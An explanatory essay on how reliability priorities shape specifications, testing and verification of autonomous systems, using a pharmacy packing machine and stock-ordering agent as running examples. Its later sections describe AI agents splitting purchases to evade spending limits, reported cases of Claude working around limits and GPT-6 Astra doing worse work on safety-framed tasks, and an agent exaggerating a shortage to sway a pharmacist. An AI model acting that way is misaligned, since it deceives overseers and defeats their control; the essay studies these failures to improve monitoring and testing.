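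Some of a robot's apparent reliability may therefore come from people its buyers never see. Figures for its autonomy can be misleading too. Starship told Communications of the ACM that its delivery robots drove autonomously 99% of the time. If a person has to drive for the other 1%, one operator can handle at most 100 robots, and only if no two ever need help at once.

The cost of an operator per robot depends on the size of the fleet. Cognicept's chief executive estimated that it takes 300 to 500 robots to keep one operator busy, but its first customer had only 60. An operator who earns $30 an hour costs 7.5 cents per robot-hour when shared among 400 robots and 50 cents when shared among 60. Small companies therefore have good reason to share operators.

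Average demand is a poor guide to how many operators a fleet needs. Suppose each of 400 robots asks for help once every 20 hours, and each request takes two minutes. One operator then has 40 minutes of work an hour. If snow triples the requests, the operator gets two hours of work every hour, and a backlog builds up, as it did for Waymo in San Francisco. Enough operators for a snowstorm would have little to do on most days, and a company should include the operators' pay when it compares the cost of robots with that of human couriers.

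Remote operators avoid one of Bainbridge's ironies, since someone who solves 20 problems an hour gets plenty of practice. But they still take over without the half-hour that a plant operator might spend learning what has been happening. Bilge Mutlu, who studies how people interact with robots, also warned of burnout among operators who keep switching between different types of robot, and of privacy problems when a stranger looks through a hospital robot's cameras.

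## How these priorities change specifications, tests and research agendas

A hospital pharmacy is choosing among three designs for a machine that packs each patient's medicines into a bag. A pharmacist checks every bag, and a bag with a wrong or missing item counts as a failure.

| Design | Bags per hour | Failures per 1,000 bags | Bags per hour minus 2 × failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 8 | 104 |
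| B | 100 | 2 | 96 |
| C | 70 | 1 | 68 |

Everyone at the hospital agrees that reliability matters more than speed. They could still buy any of the three, because that phrase fits at least three decision rules:

- **Weighted score:** subtract 2 points from hourly output for each failure per 1,000 bags, and buy the design with the highest score. This selects A.
- **Minimum standard:** buy the fastest design with at most 3 failures per 1,000 bags. This selects B.
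- **Strict priority:** buy the design with the fewest failures, and let speed decide only if there is a tie. This selects C.

The weighted score counts one failure per 1,000 bags twice as heavily as one bag per hour. It selects the least reliable design, even though its supporters can fairly say that it favours reliability. The statement that reliability matters more is therefore incomplete without the rule for choosing a design and the numbers in that rule.

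The numbers in a rule matter as much as its type. If the penalty is w points instead of 2, A wins when w is below about 3.3, B wins between 3.3 and 30, and C wins above 30. A minimum standard of 8 failures per 1,000 would select A, and a standard of 1 per 1,000 would select C.

The units can also be misleading. A packs 120 bags an hour and gets 0.8% of them wrong, which is about one failed bag an hour. It loses 16 points for this, so under the 2-point penalty one failed bag cancels out about 17 good ones. If tracing and repacking a failed bag really cancels out the benefit of 30 good ones, B is the better choice.

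### How each rule changes design and testing

Suppose engineers have a month to improve B. Under the weighted score, removing one failure per 1,000 bags is worth as much as packing two more bags an hour, so they should do whichever is easier. Under the minimum standard, B already passes, so they should spend the whole month on speed. They could let failures rise to 3 per 1,000 if that made the machine faster. Under strict priority, they should work only on failures.

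Strict priority can lead to odd choices. A machine that packed 10 bags an hour with 0.9 failures per 1,000 would rank above C. Measured failure rates are also rarely exactly equal, so speed would almost never affect the choice.

The hospital could ignore differences of less than one failure per 1,000, but then its preferences may be circular. For example, three machines might pack 70, 85 and 100 bags an hour, with 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 failures per 1,000. The hospital would prefer the second to the first because it is faster and their failure rates count as tied. It would prefer the third to the second for the same reason, but the first to the third because it is more reliable. A minimum standard avoids this problem.

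The rule also determines how much testing the hospital needs. Assume that failures are independent and that testers want an 80% chance of confirming the right answer at 95% confidence.

- To show that A has a higher weighted score than B, they need to pack about 4,000 bags on each machine.
- To show that B meets the standard of 3 per 1,000, they need about 16,000 bags, or nearly a week of continuous running.
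- To show that C fails less often than B, they need about 19,000 bags on each machine, which would take C 11 days.

A shorter test of about 1,000 bags without any failure would also be enough for the minimum standard, but B would pass it only about one time in seven.

### From a vague need to a requirement

A rule is useful only if it counts the failures people care about. Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* that engineers often specify machine-learning applications by optimisation and efficiency measures rather than requirements related to stakeholders' needs.

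The pharmacy's machine has a camera that identifies boxes of medicine, and an engineer might ask only for the highest possible accuracy on a set of photographs. One program identifies 99.5% of boxes correctly but confuses two strengths of the same drug in 200 of every 100,000 boxes. Another identifies only 98.5%, because it sets doubtful boxes aside for a pharmacist, but it confuses strengths in 1 of every 100,000. The first program scores higher on the engineer's measure, although the pharmacists would almost certainly want the second.

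Farrell and colleagues give a similar example from driving. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign will probably stop unnecessarily, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph sign may drive into traffic. An accuracy score counts each mistake as one error.

The pharmacists might express their need as "don't mix up the strengths". To make that testable, the engineers have to settle several details with them:

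1. The harm is that the machine accepts a box of the wrong strength as the right one.
2. The requirement covers every drug in stock, including dented boxes, under the pharmacy's normal lighting. It doesn't cover new packaging until staff have added it to the system.
3. When the machine is in doubt, it sets the box aside for a pharmacist.
4. It may accept a wrong strength at most once in 10,000 boxes, and may set aside at most 2% of boxes.
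5. A trial of 30,000 boxes without a mix-up would show, with 95% confidence, that it meets the first of these limits. If there is one mix-up, the trial has to continue to about 47,000.

Without the 2% limit, a machine could avoid every mix-up by setting every box aside. The requirement therefore sets standards for both reliability and efficiency, and gives the pharmacist a job. The trial also has to use the pharmacy's actual mix of boxes, since testing 30,000 boxes of paracetamol would provide very little evidence about how the machine handles other drugs.

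Some needs are harder to specify. Abeywickrama and colleagues discuss a rule in the UK Highway Code that drivers who have overtaken should move back to the left as soon as they can, but not cut in. Engineers could require a gap of two seconds, but human drivers accept less in slow traffic. Another rule is that drivers should not pull out in a way that makes someone else slow down. Whether a car obeys this rule depends partly on what the other driver does, so the specification needs assumptions about other drivers. Any safety argument that relies on those assumptions fails when a driver doesn't behave as assumed.

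Engineers can specify each robot in a swarm, but the behaviour that matters comes from the whole group. In medicine, programs that detect COVID-19 from X-rays can reach high accuracy by using irrelevant features of the images, and these programs would meet a specification that required only accuracy.

### The UK programme

Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote their paper after a September 2021 workshop in the UK's Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme. The programme consisted of a hub and six research projects, on resilience, trust, functionality, verifiability, security, and governance and regulation. One outcome was the paper's list of ten "intellectual challenges", such as how to specify human behaviour so that people and machines can cooperate.

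Moreau and Mousavi (2024), in *Trustworthiness by design*, describe how the programme's team at King's College London used automated loan decisions to study what explanations are for. An explanation can help an applicant understand and correct a decision, or help the lender show that it has followed the rules. A specification should therefore state who each explanation is for and what it must contain. In the pharmacy, a technician might need to know which sensor rejected a box, while a pharmacist needs to know which drug is missing from the bag.

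Moreau and Mousavi want verifiability to be a design goal alongside functionality, safety, security and performance. "Alongside" leaves open which goal gives way when two conflict. Chance and Abeywickrama, who worked on the 2022 paper, later came closer to a decision rule with a scoring method that compares each quality with a required minimum.

These outcomes are mostly questions, recommendations and methods. They help engineers see what a specification should cover, but they don't show that systems specified this way fail less often.

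### The 2026 roadmap

*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a June 2026 roadmap by Farrell and colleagues, came out of a five-day workshop held two years earlier at the Lorentz Center in the Netherlands. Most of the 30 participants work at universities. The organisers, Marie Farrell, Matt Luckcuck, Angelo Ferrando and Rafael Cardoso, wanted to bring together researchers who build agents and robots and specialists in formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for checking software. The specialists often lack realistic examples, and the researchers who build the systems often don't know what formal methods can do.

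The roadmap covers a wide range of verification methods, several of which could apply to the pharmacy's machine.

| Method | How it works | Possible use in the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Software explores the possible states of a simplified model | Check that the machine can never release an unfinished bag |
| Theorem proving | Engineers prove a property from a mathematical description | Prove that the arm stays inside its cage |
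| Static analysis | Software inspects the code without running it | Find a missing check in the packing program |
| Synthesis | Software generates a controller from the requirements | Produce the rules for choosing the next box |
| Runtime verification | A monitor checks the machine as it works | Stop a bag whose weight is wrong |
| Simulation and testing | Engineers try out chosen situations | Run the trial of 30,000 boxes |

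Different methods may suit different components. Farrell and colleagues describe connecting them through assumptions and guarantees. Suppose tests show that the camera causes at most 0.5 failures per 1,000 bags, assuming normal lighting. A separate analysis shows that the arm causes at most 1 per 1,000, assuming the camera has identified the boxes correctly. Together they cause at most 1.5 failures per 1,000, which is within a standard of 3. This calculation applies only under normal lighting.

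To help engineers choose a method, some participants rated the case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as how open the surroundings are and how quickly a person would have to take over. They suggest rating the methods the same way and looking for a match. Every case study scored 4 or 5 for risk, while the scores for takeover time ranged from 1 to 5. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that these ratings are subjective.

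The gap between models and reality is probably the most basic of the challenges they list, because a proof about a simplified model of a robot arm may not hold for a worn arm. Engineers also have no agreed way to combine a proof, a simulation and a trial into one level of confidence. When a system or its surroundings change, earlier results may no longer hold. If designers restrict a system too much to make it safe, it may stop being autonomous in any useful sense, as a packing machine would if it set every box aside.

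The case studies left several of these problems unsolved.

| Case study | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Robot arm that grasps space debris | Getting from simulation to real hardware |
| Simulated factory competition | Showing that the results carry over to industry |
| Underwater vehicle that follows pipes | Coping with currents and limited sensing |
| Household assistant | Serving adults, children and pets in homes that keep changing |
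| Fire-fighting drone | Recognising fires dependably and getting approval to fly |
| French Army challenge with several robots | Deciding what robots may do alone, and guaranteeing that they retreat correctly if they lose contact |

The list is slightly out of date for DAISY, the triage system, since a study with real patients has now finished.

Farrell and colleagues spread their proposed deliverables over more than 20 years. In the first ten years, they want shared benchmark cases, standard terminology, common scoring methods and templates for evidence. In the next ten, they want languages for stating what each component assumes and guarantees, monitors generated automatically from specifications, reusable safety arguments and tools that work together. After that, they want systems that verify themselves, broad acceptance by regulators, and certified systems that combine learning with explicit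 reasoning.

This is slow compared with the spread of AI agents, which companies already use in production. Most agents that people use in the next few years will have to rely on partial methods. The roadmap also counts security, ethics and performance as aspects of reliability, so anyone who puts reliability first still has to decide which of these to prioritize when they conflict.

### Hybrid design and trusted monitors

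In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2023) argue that both of the main ways of building autonomous systems are inadequate. Traditional engineering depends on knowing the requirements from the start, which is unrealistic in unpredictable surroundings, and engineers can't explain the decisions of systems that rely entirely on machine learning. Sifakis and Harel propose a hybrid design in which machine learning handles tasks such as perception, while conventional software, which engineers can analyse, makes the decisions. They present this approach as a search for trade-offs between trustworthiness and performance.

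Engineers can then prove that the conventional parts are correct, assuming that the learned parts are, which Sifakis and Harel call relative verification. If the pharmacy's camera is right for 999 of every 1,000 bags, and the rest of the machine is provably correct whenever the camera is, then at least 99.9% of bags are correct. Engineers still have to measure the camera's accuracy by testing.

Sifakis and Harel also recommend a trusted monitor for components that nobody can fully check. When the monitor detects that an untrusted system is breaking an essential rule, it switches control to a simpler, trusted system that provides a minimal safe service. Control returns to the first system once it has recovered. This approach doesn't require a separate safeguard for each type of hazard, which would be hard to provide because one catalogue for autonomous vehicles lists 176 types.

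The monitor has to act early enough. If the pharmacy's arm moves towards someone's hand, it needs a stopping distance of

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the arm's speed, t is the time the monitor takes to react and a is the rate at which the arm brakes. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 20 centimetres. At 2 metres per second it needs 60. Doubling the speed triples the clearance, so people working nearby will trigger the monitor more often, and a faster arm may end up packing fewer bags.

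But monitoring one machine doesn't make a group safe. Four cars that reach a four-way stop together and strictly obey the right-of-way rule can wait for each other forever. Sifakis and Harel therefore consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate a whole system. They reject counting simulated miles as evidence of safety, because some miles are much more informative than others. Testers could instead group situations that should produce the same result and test one from each group. For example, if the angle of a box shouldn't matter, they could test one angle per drug. They would also have to check the grouping, because learned image recognition may fail at one particular angle.

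Sifakis and Harel hold that nobody can verify the learned parts of a system in the formal, mathematical sense, but Farrell and colleagues describe a field of neural network verification, with a competition for its tools. The two views are less opposed than they seem. A tool might prove that slightly brighter light never changes how a network classifies a particular photograph, but it can't prove that the network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody has a mathematical definition of how a pedestrian looks to a camera. Farrell and colleagues list defining such properties as an open challenge.

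### Agency as an organising idea

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, starts from AI agents instead of robots. Foster argues that familiar failures, such as runaway spending, come from managing agents with concepts designed for programs whose instructions somebody wrote in advance. The paper proposes changes in six areas, which could apply like this to an agent that orders the pharmacy's stock:

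| Area | Proposed change | The stock agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | From limits to budgets | Weighs the cost of a search against the value of the order |
| Interfaces | From protocols to contracts | Knows which orders it can cancel |
| Correctness | From outputs to behaviour over time | Must keep to the rules even if it never finishes a task |
| Oversight | From commands to allocating attention | Refers only unusual orders to a pharmacist |
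| Coordination | From scheduling to negotiation | Agrees a delivery time with a supplier's agent |
| Persistence | From state to memory | Records where it learned that a supplier was unreliable |

Foster's criteria for correct behaviour correspond roughly to the three decision rules. Regret is the gap in value between the best possible policy and the one the agent follows, so it suits a weighted score. A satisficing criterion requires a result that is good enough given the agent's resources, much as a minimum standard does. A safety envelope is a set of states that the agent must never leave, whatever its goal. It comes closest to strict priority, since no gain elsewhere can make up for a breach.

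Verifying a safety envelope directly would mean checking every course of action an agent might invent, which Foster says may be intractable. Foster would instead enforce the most important rules outside the agent, in a small program that engineers can check. For example, the pharmacy's payment system could refuse any order above £5,000 that a pharmacist hasn't approved, whatever the agent's reasoning.

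This is close to Sifakis and Harel's trusted monitor, and Farrell and colleagues also want more monitoring of running systems. The three agendas differ more on timing. Foster considers monitors and trusted enforcement near-term extensions of existing techniques, while the roadmap puts monitors generated from specifications 10 to 20 years away. Both estimates could be right, because writing a few monitors by hand is much easier than generating them automatically for a system that keeps changing.

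Foster's case for treating agency as an organising idea is strongest when the idea is used to state problems. Foster describes the rest of the proposal as a research programme and leaves questions of governance and social impact to others.

### Ranking human control first

Few developers publish an explicit order of priorities. Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (September 2026) provides one for the company's own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), it ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that models may not resist shutdown or hide their reasoning.

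Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the 37-page draft is expected to guide development from 2027. The draft therefore shows what Microsoft intends, but not yet how its models behave.

An order of priorities like this changes what counts as a good test result. Two stock agents might each handle 1,000 purchases, 50 of which exceed the spending limit. Both complete the other 950. One stops and asks about all 50, while the other gets around the limit on 40 of them by splitting the purchases. An ordinary benchmark would rank the second agent higher because it completes 99% of its purchases and the first only 95%. Under Microsoft's order of priorities, the second agent has broken the rules 40 times. A suitable test would count stopping openly at a restriction as correct, and would have caught the cases in which Claude worked around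 limits on real websites.

If the ranking is treated as a strict priority, it has the same weakness as the rule that selected design C. An agent that asked for approval before every step would give people the most control and finish almost nothing. It is more workable to treat human control as a set of conditions, such as accepting shutdown and respecting restrictions, and choose the most capable model that meets them. Meeting those conditions doesn't make a model reliable, since one that always accepts shutdown can still order the wrong drug.

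### Whether anyone can verify a ranking

The main objection to such rankings is that developers can't easily tell whether a trained model follows them. In an ordinary program, an engineer can find the line that handles a stop command and confirm that it overrides everything else. A trained model contains no such line, so its developers can train it to follow the ranking but have to infer from its behaviour whether the training worked.

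Tests provide limited reassurance. If a model chose correctly in all 3,000 staged conflicts between finishing a task and obeying a restriction, its developers could be 95% confident that it violates the restriction less than once in 1,000 such conflicts. If users' tasks produced a million of these conflicts a day, the model could still commit up to 1,000 violations a day. This estimate also assumes that real conflicts resemble the staged ones. GPT-6 Astra did worse work when OpenAI presented a task as safety research, so small differences in how a task is presented can change a model's behavior.

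Foster's answer, to enforce rules outside the model, works when engineers can define a violation in terms a program can detect. The payment system can detect an order above £5,000, and it could also add up orders to the same supplier to catch an agent that splits a large order. But if an agent exaggerated a shortage to persuade a pharmacist to approve an order, the pharmacist would no longer really be in control, and the system couldn't easily detect this because every step would look permitted.

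Microsoft's draft contains some rules that engineers can enforce from outside the model and others that depend on the model itself. Engineers can build an external shutdown switch and test it like any other switch. To keep the model from hiding its reasoning, developers still have to rely on training and imperfect tests.
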